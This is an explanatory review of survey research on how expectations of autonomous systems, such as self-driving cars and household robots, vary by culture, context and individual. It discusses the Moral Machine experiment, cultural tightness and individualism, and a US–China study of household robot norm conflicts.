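# How expectations of autonomous systems differ by culture, by use and by person

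## What is a norm for an autonomous system, and why might it differ between cultures?

An autonomous system is a machine that chooses between actions without a person deciding each time, such as a service robot, a self-driving car or an AI agent that runs someone's errands online. People hold expectations about what such machines may, must and must not do. Researchers in psychology and robotics study those expectations mainly by survey. They describe a situation, list the things the machine could do, and ask which it should do. Some of the answers differ between countries. Culture is a likely explanation, but Yam, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Differences in People's Reactions and Applications of Robots*, observed that the psychology of technology had largely ignored it, although cultural psychologists had found its influence in almost every other kind of human behavior.

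Suppose a pipe bursts or a fire breaks out while a household robot's owner is in the bathroom with the door shut. The robot can knock first or go straight in. Li, Milani and colleagues (2019) put this choice to people in China and the United States as one of 15 household scenarios in *Perceptions of Domestic Robots' Normative Behavior Across Cultures*.

A value is something broad that people care about, such as safety, privacy or honesty. Two values conflict at that door, because going straight in serves safety while knocking serves privacy. A norm is a more specific, shared expectation about what an agent may, must or must not do in a kind of situation. The norm "knock before entering an occupied bathroom" protects privacy, and "get people out of a burning house" protects safety. If the robot weighs how well each option serves the two values and acts on the result, it has made a value-based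 decision. A robot whose designers gave it a fixed rule, such as always knocking, makes no such decision.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, define norms in terms of sanctions, meaning anything people say or do to convey approval or disapproval. On their account, a behavior is normative when people across a whole community, including strangers, customarily encourage it or discourage the alternative. People can state some of these norms as rules. They enforce others, such as how close to stand in conversation, without being able to put them into words. The robot meets both sorts. Anyone can state the rule about knocking, but there is no stated rule for how long to wait after the knock when there is smoke in the hallway.

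This account is hard to apply to machines. Very few people have ever scolded a household robot for barging in, so the pattern of approval and disapproval that would make a norm for robots hardly exists yet. People who answer surveys about robots are probably drawing on norms for human guests and helpers, or on their own ideas of what robots are like.

It also matters which question people answered. A norm judgment says what the robot should do, and people can make it before the robot has moved. A blame judgment says how much blame the robot deserves for what it did, such as knocking and waiting while the owner suffered burns. Someone may think the robot should have gone in but blame it little because the fire looked small from the corridor. Acceptance, meaning willingness to use a system or have it nearby, is separate from both judgments. A person who would never let a robot into the house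 can still have firm views on whether it should knock. So if people in one country like robots more than people in another, that doesn't show whether the two groups disagree about how robots should behave.

### Culture, use and person

Two people may disagree about the bathroom door because they grew up in different cultures, because they have different machines or emergencies in mind, or because they differ as individuals.

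A system's application is what it is used for, such as driving, surgery, care or housework. Leibo and colleagues point out that appropriate behavior for a comedy-writing assistant is not appropriate for a customer-service agent. The same holds for a robot that lifts patients and one that vacuums. Within one application, what is appropriate also depends on the context, meaning features of the situation such as who is present and how serious the danger is. For example, a burst pipe and a house fire are different contexts for the same robot at the same door. Individuals in the same country also differ about the same case, as when some people mind more than others who sees them in the bath.

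Norms for human behavior give a rough idea of how much expectations might depend on culture and how much on context. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies, who rated how appropriate 15 behaviors, such as arguing, eating and flirting, are in ten situations, from a funeral to a city bus. The 150 combinations ranked similarly everywhere, and the researchers call the variation between societies relatively small. They also asked what would bother someone who disapproved. Whether people found an act vulgar depended almost entirely on the behavior, while whether they found it inconsiderate depended mostly on the situation. After the researchers accounted for the behavior, 9% of the variation remained for vulgarity and 60% for lack of consideration. If expectations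 of robots follow the same pattern, they should vary more with context than with country, at least where the complaint is lack of consideration. However, the pattern may not carry over from people to machines.

In most studies "culture" means country of residence. Li and colleagues used internet addresses to check that their American participants were in the United States. Vignoles, Kirchner-Häusler and colleagues (2024), in *Are Mediterranean Societies "Cultures of Honor?"*, used stricter criteria and kept only people who were born in the country, had lived there for at least half their lives and belonged to its ethnic majority. Neither procedure measures what people believe, and norms can vary widely within a country. *Where You Are Is Who You Are?* lists differences in the strictness of norms among the US states, with Mississippi and Alabama near one end and California and Oregon near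 the other. Two national samples can also differ in age, sex and schooling, and any of these may produce a difference that is mistaken for a cultural one.

Some researchers therefore add value scales, sets of statements that people rate for agreement. They either give the scale to their own participants or use a published score for the country, most often one of Geert Hofstede's. A national score says little about any one resident's values. Ratings aren't perfectly comparable between countries either, since people in some places use the ends of a scale more freely or agree more readily with any statement. Eriksson and colleagues found that their scale of moral priorities had the same basic structure across societies but that some items worked differently, and they advise caution in comparing countries on it.

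### Four explanations of cultural difference

Researchers place societies on a scale from individualism to collectivism, according to how far they stress the individual or the group. In *AI and Culture*, Barnes, Zhang and Valenzuela (2024) conclude from a review that individualists may be more prone to see AI as something outside the self that intrudes on their uniqueness and autonomy. Collectivists are more likely to see it as an extension of the self, according to *How reactions to AI are shaped by cultural differences*, an article from Esade, Valenzuela's business school. Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI, describes a related difference in how much people in different cultures look to their surroundings for guidance on what to think and do.

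The review concerns how people feel about AI, which is closer to acceptance than to norms. It is only an inference from the review that individualists might want a robot that obeys and leaves the decisions to them, while collectivists might give it more room to act and want it to take everyone present into account.

Tight cultures have stronger norms and tolerate less deviation than loose ones. The main evidence is a survey of 33 nations that the psychologist Michele Gelfand and others published in 2011. Participants rated statements such as "People in this country almost always comply with social norms". They also judged how appropriate 12 behaviors, such as kissing or singing, were in each of 15 situations, such as in a restaurant or on a bus. *Study rates 'tight, 'loose' scenarios in 33 countries* (Catt, 2011) reports 6,823 participants and scores from 1.6 for Ukraine, the loosest, to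 12.3 for Pakistan, with the United States at 5.1. In a later review, Gelfand (2012) connects tightness with a history of threat. Nations with more disease, natural disaster, scarcity and territorial conflict had stricter norms, which she argues help people coordinate to survive.

We would therefore expect people in tight cultures to want the robot at the door to follow the rule, and to disapprove more strongly when it doesn't, while people in loose cultures would allow it more discretion. But Gelfand adds that every culture has tight and loose domains, and that a domain especially important to a country, such as individual rights in the United States, may become tight. An American could then be strict about how a robot handles private information but relaxed about its manners.

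Tightness overlaps only moderately with collectivism. Gelfand classes Japan and Singapore as collectivist and tight, Brazil as collectivist and loose, Germany and Austria as individualist and tight, and the United States as individualist and loose. Because Japan and the United States differ on both scales, either scale could explain a gap between the two countries. Comparing Japan with Brazil, or Germany with the United States, would do more to separate the two explanations.

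Another way to compare cultures is by what gives a person worth, and Vignoles and colleagues describe three types. Psychologists label North America and northwestern Europe dignity cultures, where each person has equal worth that others cannot easily take away, and people expect to act by their own standards. They usually label East Asia a face culture, where worth depends on other people's regard and on fulfilling one's role. Breaking a norm there means losing face, and humility and harmony matter. In an honor culture, worth depends on both self-image and reputation, and a person shares it with their family and needs to defend it.

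If a robot notices its owner telling guests something false, people in a dignity culture would presumably tolerate it correcting the owner in front of the guests. People in a face culture would want it to take the owner aside, and people in an honor culture would want it to keep the family's failings from outsiders.

Cultural labels such as "face culture" are less reliable than they seem. Vignoles and colleagues asked 2,942 students in 11 societies what they valued themselves and what most people around them valued. East Asian students rated face values as more typical of their society than students elsewhere did of theirs, though some of the gaps were marginal. They did not stand out in what they valued personally, and students in the Middle East and North Africa personally endorsed face values most. People asked "What should the robot do?" might answer from their own values or from what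 they think most people around them value. A theory of face cultures predicts a difference between countries much more securely if they do the latter.

Relational mobility is the ease with which people in a society can form new relationships and leave old ones. Researchers usually measure it by asking people whether those around them have many chances to get to know others and would leave a group they disliked, as *Motivations to reciprocate cooperation and punish defection* explains. Robert Thomson and others measured it in 39 societies for *Relational mobility predicts social behaviors in 39 countries*. They recruited nearly 17,000 people through Facebook advertisements, according to *Relational mobility may influence your interpersonal behaviors* (2018), and found the highest levels in the Americas, Europe and Australasia and the lowest in Asia and the Middle East. The high levels in Latin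 America surprised them because social scientists usually call the region collectivist.

Where friends are hard to replace, people have more to lose by voicing an opinion that makes them look untrustworthy. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) applied this idea to the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone sacrifices one. Earlier experiments had shown that people distrust those who endorse the sacrifice. Across the countries with a mobility score, people were less willing to divert the trolley where mobility was lower (a correlation of 0.67). However, the Asian countries accounted for most of the pattern, and the participants were volunteers on a website, about a third of them young college-educated men. In all 42 countries, people still ranked three versions of the problem in the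 same order.

Applied to machines, the idea suggests that people in low-mobility societies will be less willing to approve of a machine that sacrifices one person to save several, and will care more about whether a household robot offends a friend. The first prediction holds only if approving of such a sacrifice looks as bad to others when a machine makes it as when a human does. Awad and colleagues asked only about a human decision-maker.

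### Reading the numbers

Surveys usually report averages, but whether a gap between two countries' averages is large depends on how much people vary within each country. Li and colleagues' participants rated the option of knocking first on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The Chinese participants averaged 4.79 and the Americans 4.32. The standard deviation, which measures how far people spread around their country's average, was close to 2 points in both countries, so the gap of 0.47 points is about a quarter of a standard deviation. If one Chinese and one American participant were picked at random, the Chinese participant would favor knocking more strongly about 57 times in 100, with ties split evenly, compared with 50 if there were no difference between the countries.

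An effect size expresses a difference relative to that spread. A common measure is eta squared, the share of the variation in answers that is associated with a given factor. Country was associated with 1.5% of the variation in answers about knocking. By a widespread convention, 1% is small, 6% is medium and 14% is large. The same result had a p-value of .001, which means that if the two populations did not differ, chance would produce a gap at least this big in about one in a thousand surveys. With more than 700 participants, even a small difference can easily produce a low p-value, so a low p-value does not show that the effect is large.

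Correlations between country averages, like the 0.67 for relational mobility, mislead in another way. Averaging removes the disagreement inside each country, and a trait can line up closely with national averages while telling little about any individual. (The intraclass correlation, the share of all variation that lies between countries, addresses this directly.)

An interaction effect occurs when the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. Suppose support for going straight in is one point higher for a fire than for a burst pipe in both China and the United States. Then context matters, and country may too, but they don't interact. If the fire instead raises support by two points in one country and not at all in the other, context and country interact, and no single statement about what people want in an emergency is true of both countries.

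Acierno, Tedaldi and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity to social norm interventions is not amplified in tighter nations*, tested for an interaction of this sort among people. They expected messages about what others think of climate change to work better in tight countries, and analyzed data from 16,089 participants in 42 countries. One message, which told people how many of their compatriots regard climate change as an emergency, raised belief in climate change by 2.3 points out of 100 in loose countries and had no detectable effect in tight ones, the reverse of the prediction. But this interaction was no longer significant once the researchers corrected for having run twelve tests, one for each combination of three messages and four outcomes. Interactions generally take far more participants to detect than plain differences do, so a small survey that finds no interaction has not shown that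 context works alike in both countries.

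## Whom should a self-driving car spare, and do countries disagree?

The brakes of a self-driving car fail as it approaches a crosswalk. If it stays on course, it will kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves into a barrier, it will kill the man, woman and boy inside. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) put dilemmas like this one to visitors to a website that opened in June 2016. By December 2017, it had collected 39.61 million decisions from about 2.3 million users in 233 countries and territories.

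Visitors to the website answered the question, "What should the self-driving car do?" Their answers are therefore judgments about what a car should do, which can differ sharply from people's willingness to use one. *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel, 2024) describes earlier surveys by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016), in which participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its passengers when this would save more pedestrians. They were much less willing to buy a car that might sacrifice them.

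### How the website built its dilemmas

The website used 20 characters, among them a baby in a stroller, a pregnant woman, a doctor, an executive, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. Each dilemma set one group of up to five characters against another, and users clicked on the outcome they preferred. A session had 13 dilemmas. Twelve of them covered six features, with two dilemmas for each feature: species (humans or pets), number, age, sex, fitness and social status. The other dilemma was completely random.

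Awad and colleagues explain in their supplement that, in a dilemma about age, the program matched each character with an older one of the same sex, such as a girl with an elderly woman, and put all the younger ones on one side. In a dilemma about number, both sides had the same characters, but one side also had extra ones. This kept the other features equal between the two sides. In every dilemma, the program also randomly varied whether the car had to swerve to spare a group, whether that group was in the car or on the street, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

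That makes nine factors and about 26 million possible dilemmas. Most surveys test only two or three such factors, because each extra one multiplies the number of participants they need. The advantage of varying all nine together is that researchers can estimate how much each one counts when it competes with the rest. (Researchers have since put the same dilemmas to language models.)

### What the answers showed

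The researchers summarized the answers with the average marginal component effect (AMCE), which is the change in the probability of a choice caused by one feature, averaged over all the others. For age it was 0.49. In an age dilemma the car spares one side and kills the other, so the probabilities of sparing the young and sparing the old add up to 1. If they also differ by 0.49, participants spared the young 74.5% of the time and the old 25.5%. The AMCE would be 0 if age made no difference and 1 if everyone always spared the young.

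The AMCE averages over dilemmas that differ in other ways. In some age dilemmas the younger group was crossing on a red light, and in others it was sitting in the car. A user who usually spared children may have made an exception for children who ignored the signal, and the average would hide this. The AMCE also averages over users, so it would be the same whether a quarter of them always favored the old or all of them did so a quarter of the time.

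The three strongest preferences were for humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Users moderately preferred pedestrians who crossed legally, and on average they also favored women, fit people and people of high status. Their preferences for sparing pedestrians over passengers and for staying on course were the weakest of the nine. Among single characters, users favored the baby most, followed by the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman. They spared a girl 15 percentage points more often than an adult man, and they spared criminals less often than dogs. The preference for the young conflicts with Germany's ethics rules for automated driving, which prohibit any distinction by age.

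Almost 493,000 users also reported their age, sex, education, income, politics and religious views. The researchers divided them into two groups on each characteristic, such as conservatives and progressives, and compared the groups. Both groups always leaned the same way on all nine preferences. For instance, men and women both favored female characters, though women did so more strongly. In a regression that included all six characteristics, none had a sizable effect.

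Individuals still disagreed. Age was one of the three strongest preferences, yet a quarter of the choices about it spared the older side. The demographic result means that sex, income and politics do little to predict who will disagree.

### Three groups of countries

To compare countries, the researchers calculated nine AMCEs for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents. They standardized these scores, so a score of −1 on age means that a country's preference for the young is one standard deviation weaker than the average country's. The distance between two countries' sets of nine scores measured how differently their respondents had answered.

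A clustering program started with each country in its own group. It repeatedly merged the two groups whose merger added least to the variation within groups, until it had joined all the countries in a single tree. The tree has three large branches near the top.

The researchers call these three groups of countries Western, Eastern and Southern, but the names are only roughly geographical. The Western group contains North America and many European countries of Protestant, Catholic and Orthodox background, with the Scandinavian countries close together within it. The Eastern group includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern group consists of Latin America, France and some other places with French influence.

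France's answers resembled Latin America's more than Scandinavia's, so European countries do not form a single group here. East Asia isn't a distinct group either, because its Confucian societies are grouped with Islamic ones. A theory that attributes differences between Japanese and Swedish users to Confucian culture would have to explain why Saudi users answered more like the Japanese.

The groups differed most clearly on age. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern group than elsewhere and strongest in the Southern group, and the preference for sparing high-status characters followed the same pattern. Southern countries also had an especially strong preference for sparing women and fit people, and a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets. The preference for lawful pedestrians and the slight preference for pedestrians over passengers were about the same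 in all three groups.

These are mostly differences in how strongly people held a preference. Eastern users did not, as a group, want cars to spare the old at the expense of the young. Standardizing also exaggerates differences between countries, because it stretches every factor to the same scale, including those on which countries barely differ. A chart of standardized scores can show three very different shapes even when large majorities in all three groups would choose the same outcome.

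The grouping is fairly stable. Other clustering methods gave similar results, and the same three groups appeared when the researchers used only answers from people who had looked at the pictures without opening the written descriptions, so translation is unlikely to explain the groups. But a clustering program will find groups in almost any data, and it may put two very similar countries in different groups.

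### Is it culture?

The researchers next examined which facts about a country correlate with its preferences. They used Spearman's rank correlation (rho), which is 1 when two measures put countries in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated.

| Measure of the country | What increases with it | Rho | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural distance from the United States | Difference from American answers | 0.49 | 72 |
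| Individualism | Preference for sparing more people | 0.50 | 87 |
| Individualism | Preference for sparing the young | 0.43 | 87 |
| Economic inequality | Preference for people of high status | 0.41 | 98 |
| National income per person | Preference for lawful pedestrians | 0.34 | 110 |
| Rule of law | Preference for lawful pedestrians | 0.30 | 122 |
| Women's health and survival relative to men's | Preference for women | 0.29 | 104 |

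The measure of cultural distance comes from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs and priorities. The correlation of 0.49 means that people in countries culturally closer to the United States tended to answer more like Americans. Squaring it gives 0.24, so cultural distance accounts for about a quarter of the variation in how countries rank.

Awad and colleagues suggest that individualist cultures stress the distinct value of each person, which would favor saving the greater number, while collectivist cultures stress respect for older people. The claim about collectivist cultures fits Japan and Taiwan but fits Latin America poorly. Social scientists usually call Latin America collectivist, yet it belongs to the Southern group, which had the strongest preference for sparing the young. Respect for older people may be important in some collectivist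 cultures and not in others. If so, the individualism scale is too coarse to explain the result.

Several of the other correlations concern wealth and institutions more than values. In poorer countries with weaker legal institutions, users were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally. The researchers think this is because people there see rules broken more often and punished less. Someone who crosses a six-lane road every day because there is no crosswalk has a good reason to excuse a stranger for jaywalking. If that person moved to a city with crosswalks on every block, they might answer differently even if their values stayed the same.

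The researchers report that the main relationships held when they controlled for several other national characteristics, but they do not claim to have found the causes. Individualism and wealth often go together, so they are hard to separate in data from about a hundred countries, many of them neighbors with a shared history.

### Who answered

Moral Machine users chose to take part after finding the website, often because someone had shared it, so they were not a representative sample. Of those who gave their sex, only 27% were women, and most users were in their twenties or thirties and had been to college.

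For the United States, the researchers reweighted the answers to match the population on sex, age, income and education. The direction and order of the preferences stayed the same, except for the small preference concerning passengers and pedestrians. This check is reassuring, but it covers only one country. Where fewer people are online or can read one of the website's ten languages, the volunteers may be much less representative of the population.

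Some national samples were also small. The smallest had 101 respondents and the largest 448,125. If 101 people each complete one session, they make about 200 choices in age dilemmas, which gives the country's AMCE for age a margin of error of roughly ±0.12. That is large enough to make many comparisons between countries uncertain, even with 39.61 million choices in the full dataset.

The researchers reply to such worries that the answers line up with cultural groupings and economic measures that others had established independently. Random noise would not produce that match, but a consistent bias in who answered could. For example, the gap between educated young men in Tokyo and Toronto may run in the same direction as the gap between the general populations of their countries, but be larger or smaller.

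Bigman and Gray (2020) provide a better check in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*. They recruited 1,174 people in the United States and 1,178 in the United Kingdom, in samples that roughly matched the two populations in age, sex and ethnicity. Half of them had to choose between killing one kind of person and killing another, and their preferences closely matched the Moral Machine's worldwide results. Self-selection in the Moral Machine therefore doesn't seem to have distorted the general pattern, at least in these two Western countries. Data from two such similar countries can't show whether the gaps between the Western, Eastern and Southern groups would remain with better sampling.

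### What people want when they can refuse to choose

The other half of Bigman and Gray's participants could also choose to have the car treat both kinds of people equally, and most did. Among participants who had to choose between men and women, 87.7% would save the women, but 97.9% of those who could choose equal treatment did so. With that option, about 80% wanted the car to treat children and elderly people equally. Equal treatment was the most popular answer for every feature except the number of people.

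This is a serious objection to reading the Moral Machine as a record of norms. "A car must not choose by sex" is also a norm, but the website offered no way to express it. People who held that view still had to choose one of the two pictures.

The Moral Machine team replied (Awad et al., 2020) that the wording favored equality, because the first two options mentioned killing and the third did not. Participants might have liked the third option less if it had said that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people." In a second study, with 843 Americans, Bigman and Gray had already tried a more neutral wording, in which the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. It remained very high for sex (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), but 53.1%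 now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law.

The team also argued that users who wanted a car to ignore age could have ignored it themselves, by deciding based on whether the car had to swerve or who was crossing legally. If millions had done so, the effect of age would have disappeared. This is true, but it is a demanding standard for people clicking through a game, and a person can believe in equal treatment as a policy and still choose to save the child when shown the two pictures.

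The best evidence in the reply comes from another part of the website, where users could set a slider for each of the nine factors after a session, with equal treatment at the midpoint. In all, 585,531 people moved at least one slider. The most common positions favored humans over pets, more lives over fewer, younger people over older people, and lawful pedestrians over unlawful ones. For sex, fitness, swerving, and passengers against pedestrians, the most common position was the midpoint. Social status was the only clear reversal. Users had favored executives over homeless people in the dilemmas but asked for equal treatment on the sliders. However, these were the same self-selected users, and each slider started at a position that the program had estimated from the user's own choices, which may have pulled the answers toward those choices.

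Under both methods, people want a car to save more lives and don't want it to choose by sex, fitness or status. The results differ on age, and support for favoring lawful pedestrians depends on the wording. The three groups of countries differ most on age, status, sex and fitness, so much of the recorded disagreement between cultures may be about how people break a tie that many of them would rather a car didn't break.

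Small changes in the task can also move answers as much as many national differences do. Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2019), in *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, gave American participants a dilemma with one pedestrian and one passenger. Of those given five seconds to decide, 21.5% sacrificed the pedestrian, compared with 36.5% of those given thirty. The figure was 32.4% among participants who imagined themselves as the passenger and 22.8% among those who imagined themselves as the pedestrian. The exact figures are uncertain because the researchers excluded about a quarter of the sample for answering too slowly or too quickly for their group. Even so, a country's answers may change with the conditions under which they are collected.

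### Trolleys in 42 countries

The Moral Machine website also had a section with three traditional versions of the trolley problem. Awad and colleagues used it to ask 70,000 people in 42 countries what a man standing near the tracks should do. In the version called Switch, he can divert the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead of five. In Loop, the side track leads back to the five, and the trolley stops only because it hits the one person. In Footbridge, he has to push a large person off a bridge to stop the trolley.

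On average across countries, 81% of participants would make the sacrifice in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge. The order was the same in all 42 countries. The gap between Switch and Loop was also similar everywhere once the samples were large enough, but the gap between Loop and Footbridge varied a good deal. Culture seems to have little effect on whether people think using a person's body as a brake is worse than killing them as a side effect, and more effect on how bad they think it is to push someone.

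Americans were far more willing to make the sacrifice than people in China or Japan. But the United States was among the most willing of the Western countries, and China and Japan were among the least willing of the Eastern ones, so a researcher who compared only the United States with Japan would overestimate the difference between East and West. The same could happen in studies of robots, many of which compare just these countries.

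Willingness to make the sacrifice varied widely within Asia, and was higher in countries with more relational mobility, the ease with which people can replace old relationships with new ones. Among the Asian countries alone, the correlation was 0.95 in Switch and 0.93 in Footbridge, but these figures rest on only six countries, and the true correlation in Footbridge could plausibly be as low as 0.50. Across all 23 countries with a mobility score, the relationship held after the researchers controlled for individualism, religiosity and national income.

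The website's volunteers were mostly young and male, but willingness to sacrifice one life to save several isn't limited to educated internet users. *Small-scale utilitarianism* reports high acceptance of such sacrifices in one horticultural population in Nicaragua.

### Risk instead of certain death

The Moral Machine's scenarios assume that the car can identify with certainty who is a child and who is a doctor, and that everyone in its path is certain to die. Awad and colleagues call these assumptions technologically unrealistic but say they needed them to keep the project manageable.

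Krügel reviews the objections that philosophers have raised. Davnall (2020) argues that the physics of steering and braking make it always best for a car to brake hard when a crash is unavoidable. Himmelreich (2018) points out that a car with enough control to choose its victims could probably have avoided the accident. Others object that real situations offer more than two options. Nearly all of these critics raise the problem of uncertainty, since people may judge a small chance of serious harm very differently from a certain death.

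Cars constantly distribute risk among road users. For example, a car that moves left to give a cyclist more room gets closer to oncoming traffic. In a representative German survey, Krügel and a coauthor showed participants interactive pictures of situations like this and asked where the car should drive. Participants did not want the car to minimize the chance of a collision, and they were willing to accept some risk themselves to benefit others. People say the opposite when asked about buying a car that might sacrifice them in a crash.

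*The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving* (Krügel and Uhl, 2025) extended the question to almost 11,000 participants in eight culturally different countries. In every country, the vast majority weighed the probability of an accident against its severity rather than simply minimizing the probability. The weight they gave to each hardly differed between countries. Participants in all eight countries also did not want cyclists to get more protection than their greater vulnerability called for. The conflict between what people approve of and what they want for themselves disappeared in every country.

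Krügel and Uhl conclude that countries will find it easier to agree on the ethics of risk than on the ethics of crashing. Their result is strong evidence that culture matters little for one important part of driving, but it doesn't contradict the Moral Machine. The Moral Machine's groups of countries differ mainly on age, status and sex, whereas this study is about probability and severity. People in two countries could agree completely on how much space a car should leave a cyclist and still disagree about whether it should spare a child rather than a grandmother. Cars have to decide how much space to leave on almost every trip, but they almost never have to choose whom to spare.

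### Ordinary driving

Self-driving taxis now operate in several American cities, and people have often complained about how they drive in everyday traffic. Krügel mentions one taxi that drove on the wrong side of the road for almost half a minute to get past unicyclists and scooters, and another that stopped in the middle of a busy intersection during the morning rush hour.

Expectations of ordinary driving could well differ between countries, since human drivers' habits do. Tolbert and Nojoumian surveyed 157 people in the United States, Germany and Panama in 2022 about how they drive and how they would want a self-driving car to drive. Seven questions about each dealt with speed, lane changes, acceleration and passing. The answers produce a score from 0 for very cautious to 1 for very aggressive. Tolbert and Nojoumian (2026), in *Analysis of Cross-Cultural Trust and Vehicle Operation Metrics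 for Self-Driving Cars*, report these averages:

| Country | Participants | Own driving | Preferred self-driving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Germany | 66 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Panama | 41 | 0.31 | 0.23 |

Overall, people wanted the car to drive more cautiously than they did themselves, although the difference among Americans was small and could be due to chance. The Panamanians wanted the most cautious car. If one American and one Panamanian participant were picked at random, the American would want the more aggressive car about 67 times in 100, with ties split evenly.

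That is a larger gap than many in this field, but the samples make it hard to interpret. The German and American participants came mainly from an online survey exchange, while the Panamanians were local contacts who passed the survey on to their peers. The Panamanians were on average about six years older than the Americans and had less formal education. Men made up 68% of the American sample but 36% of the German one. Adjusting for age, sex and education reduced the gap between Panama and Germany from about 0.11 to 0.09, and it was no longer statistically significant (p = .079). Even after the adjustment, the Panamanians described their own driving as more cautious.

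*Cross-Cultural Expectations From Self-Driving Cars* (Tolbert and Nojoumian, 2025), an earlier analysis of the survey, raised the possibility that Panama needs "a vastly different technology." The later figures don't support so strong a claim. The 2025 paper also suggests worse roads and lower use of digital technology as possible causes, neither of which is a difference in values.

The survey found no significant difference between Americans and Germans on any of its measures. This doesn't show that the two groups agree, because the survey had so few participants that its chance of detecting a difference of the size it observed was at best about one in four. Some questions were about what people expected the car to do and others were about what they would find comfortable, neither of which is quite the same as what people think the car should do.

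The answers also varied with people's trust in AI. People who distrusted AI wanted a car more cautious than themselves, while those who trusted it were content with one that drove as they did. Controlling for country, a person with complete trust would want a car about 0.23 points more aggressive than a person with none. That difference is larger than the gap between any two of the countries, although few people are at either extreme.

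Countries divide differently again over whether people would get into a self-driving car at all. According to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Globally nearly two-thirds of people would not feel safe in self-driving cars*, the share of people who would feel safe in a car without a driver is highest in Denmark, at 46%, followed by Afghanistan and the United Arab Emirates, both at 44%. At the other end, 88% of people in the Philippines and 86% in Indonesia, Zambia and Paraguay would not feel safe.

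## What should a household robot do when norms conflict?

A robot that cooks, cleans and shops would face conflicts between norms every day, usually with far less at stake than in a car crash. Li and colleagues, whose survey included the robot at the bathroom door, asked people in the United States and China how such a robot should set its priorities. They say nobody had done this before.

The researchers started from ten norms for a household robot: protect people from danger, consider their feelings, protect their privacy, keep sensitive information secure, finish its task efficiently, obey social rules, follow its owner's commands, accommodate what people are doing, tell the truth, and serve its owner's interests. Some of these, such as safety and honesty, are broad values rather than norms, but each scenario turned them into specific actions the robot could take.

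In one scenario, the participant is hosting a dinner. The robot overhears a conversation and works out that a guest may be allergic to something in the next dish. It could interrupt and tell everyone, which puts safety first. It could quietly tell the host, which spares people's feelings. Or it could do nothing, because interrupting is bad manners.

### What the ratings measure

Participants rated each option separately from 1 to 7. No option fully satisfies every norm, so someone who rates interrupting above doing nothing is putting the guest's safety above table manners. Asking people in the abstract whether safety matters more than manners would reveal much less, because almost everyone would say yes.

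Separate ratings also show how hard the choice is. A participant who rates interrupting 7 and telling the host 1 has a clear priority, while one who rates them 5 and 6 would accept either.

The method assumes that each option stands for one norm, which isn't always true. For example, having the robot quietly tell the host protects the guest as well as everyone's feelings, because the host can take the dish away. So a high rating for that option doesn't show that people care more about feelings than about safety.

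The researchers also varied the context. Every participant read all 15 scenarios, but saw a randomly assigned version of each. In the allergy scenario, the guests were friends or family, the allergy was slight or severe, and either the host or the robot served the dish, which makes eight versions. Because of the random assignment, a reliable difference in ratings between a slight and a severe allergy must come from the severity. Researchers can't randomly assign people to countries, so the survey gives stronger evidence about context than about culture.

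The researchers dropped participants who didn't finish, rushed through or failed an attention check, which left 301 of 481 Americans and 435 of 648 Chinese. Together, they rated 39 options. The paper reports on the six scenarios the researchers found most informative. The other nine may well have produced smaller differences between the countries, so the published results probably make the two countries look further apart than the full survey would.

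The table shows the options on which the researchers compared the two countries directly.

| Scenario | What the robot could do | United States | China | Variation associated with country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guest's allergy | Interrupt and tell everyone | 4.49 | 3.56 | 5.7% |
| Guest's allergy | Do nothing | 1.66 | 4.21 | 39.0% |
| Hallway | Keep to the right | 2.65 | 3.34 | 4.1% |
| Hallway | Move aside to accommodate the person | 5.61 | 4.64 | 8.8% |
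| Bathroom emergency | Go straight in | 5.35 | 4.56 | 3.9% |
| Bathroom emergency | Knock first | 4.32 | 4.79 | 1.5% |
| Groceries | Ask the owner | 5.97 | 5.35 | 5.2% |
| Groceries | Look up past purchases | 3.72 | 4.47 | 3.7% |
| Judging an outfit | Be honest | 5.40 | 4.69 | 4.8% |
| Judging an outfit | Be tactful | 3.94 | 5.14 | 10.0% |

### Where the two countries agree

In the allergy scenario, both American and Chinese participants most wanted the robot to tell only the host, so a robot that always did this would follow both groups' first choice. They disagreed about the other two options. Americans firmly rejected doing nothing, while Chinese participants were close to neutral about it and preferred it to interrupting. A randomly chosen Chinese participant would rate doing nothing higher than a randomly chosen American would nearly nine times in ten. Country was associated with 39%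 of the variation in these ratings, far more than for any other option.

In the hallway scenario, the robot has learned to keep to the right, and someone walks toward it on the same side. Its options are to stay on the right, move left for the person's safety, or move left to accommodate the person. Both groups wanted the robot to give way, and they were even less willing to let it stay on the right if the person was elderly or disabled. The Chinese participants rated staying on the right only 3.34, well below the 4.64 they gave moving left to accommodate the person, so Li and colleagues overstate their result when they write that the Chinese would prefer the robot to obey the social rule. The second and third options describe the same movement, so people who disagreed about them disagreed only about the robot's reason for moving.

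The groceries scenario has a similar pattern. A robot is ordering food online but lacks some information, such as which payment method to use. It can ask its owner, which is safer for the owner's data, or find the answer in old orders, which is quicker. Both groups preferred that it ask, but the preference was much stronger among American participants, whose ratings of the two options differed by 2.25 points, compared with 0.88 among Chinese participants.

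In another scenario, the robot has witnessed an accident and a third party is investigating. Across both countries, the option participants favoured most was for the robot to give evidence only if its owner told it to (5.40). Always telling the truth came second (4.71), and giving evidence only when it helped the owner came last (3.95). Americans were less keen on the robot always telling the truth when the owner was responsible for the accident (3.99) than when the owner was not (4.70).

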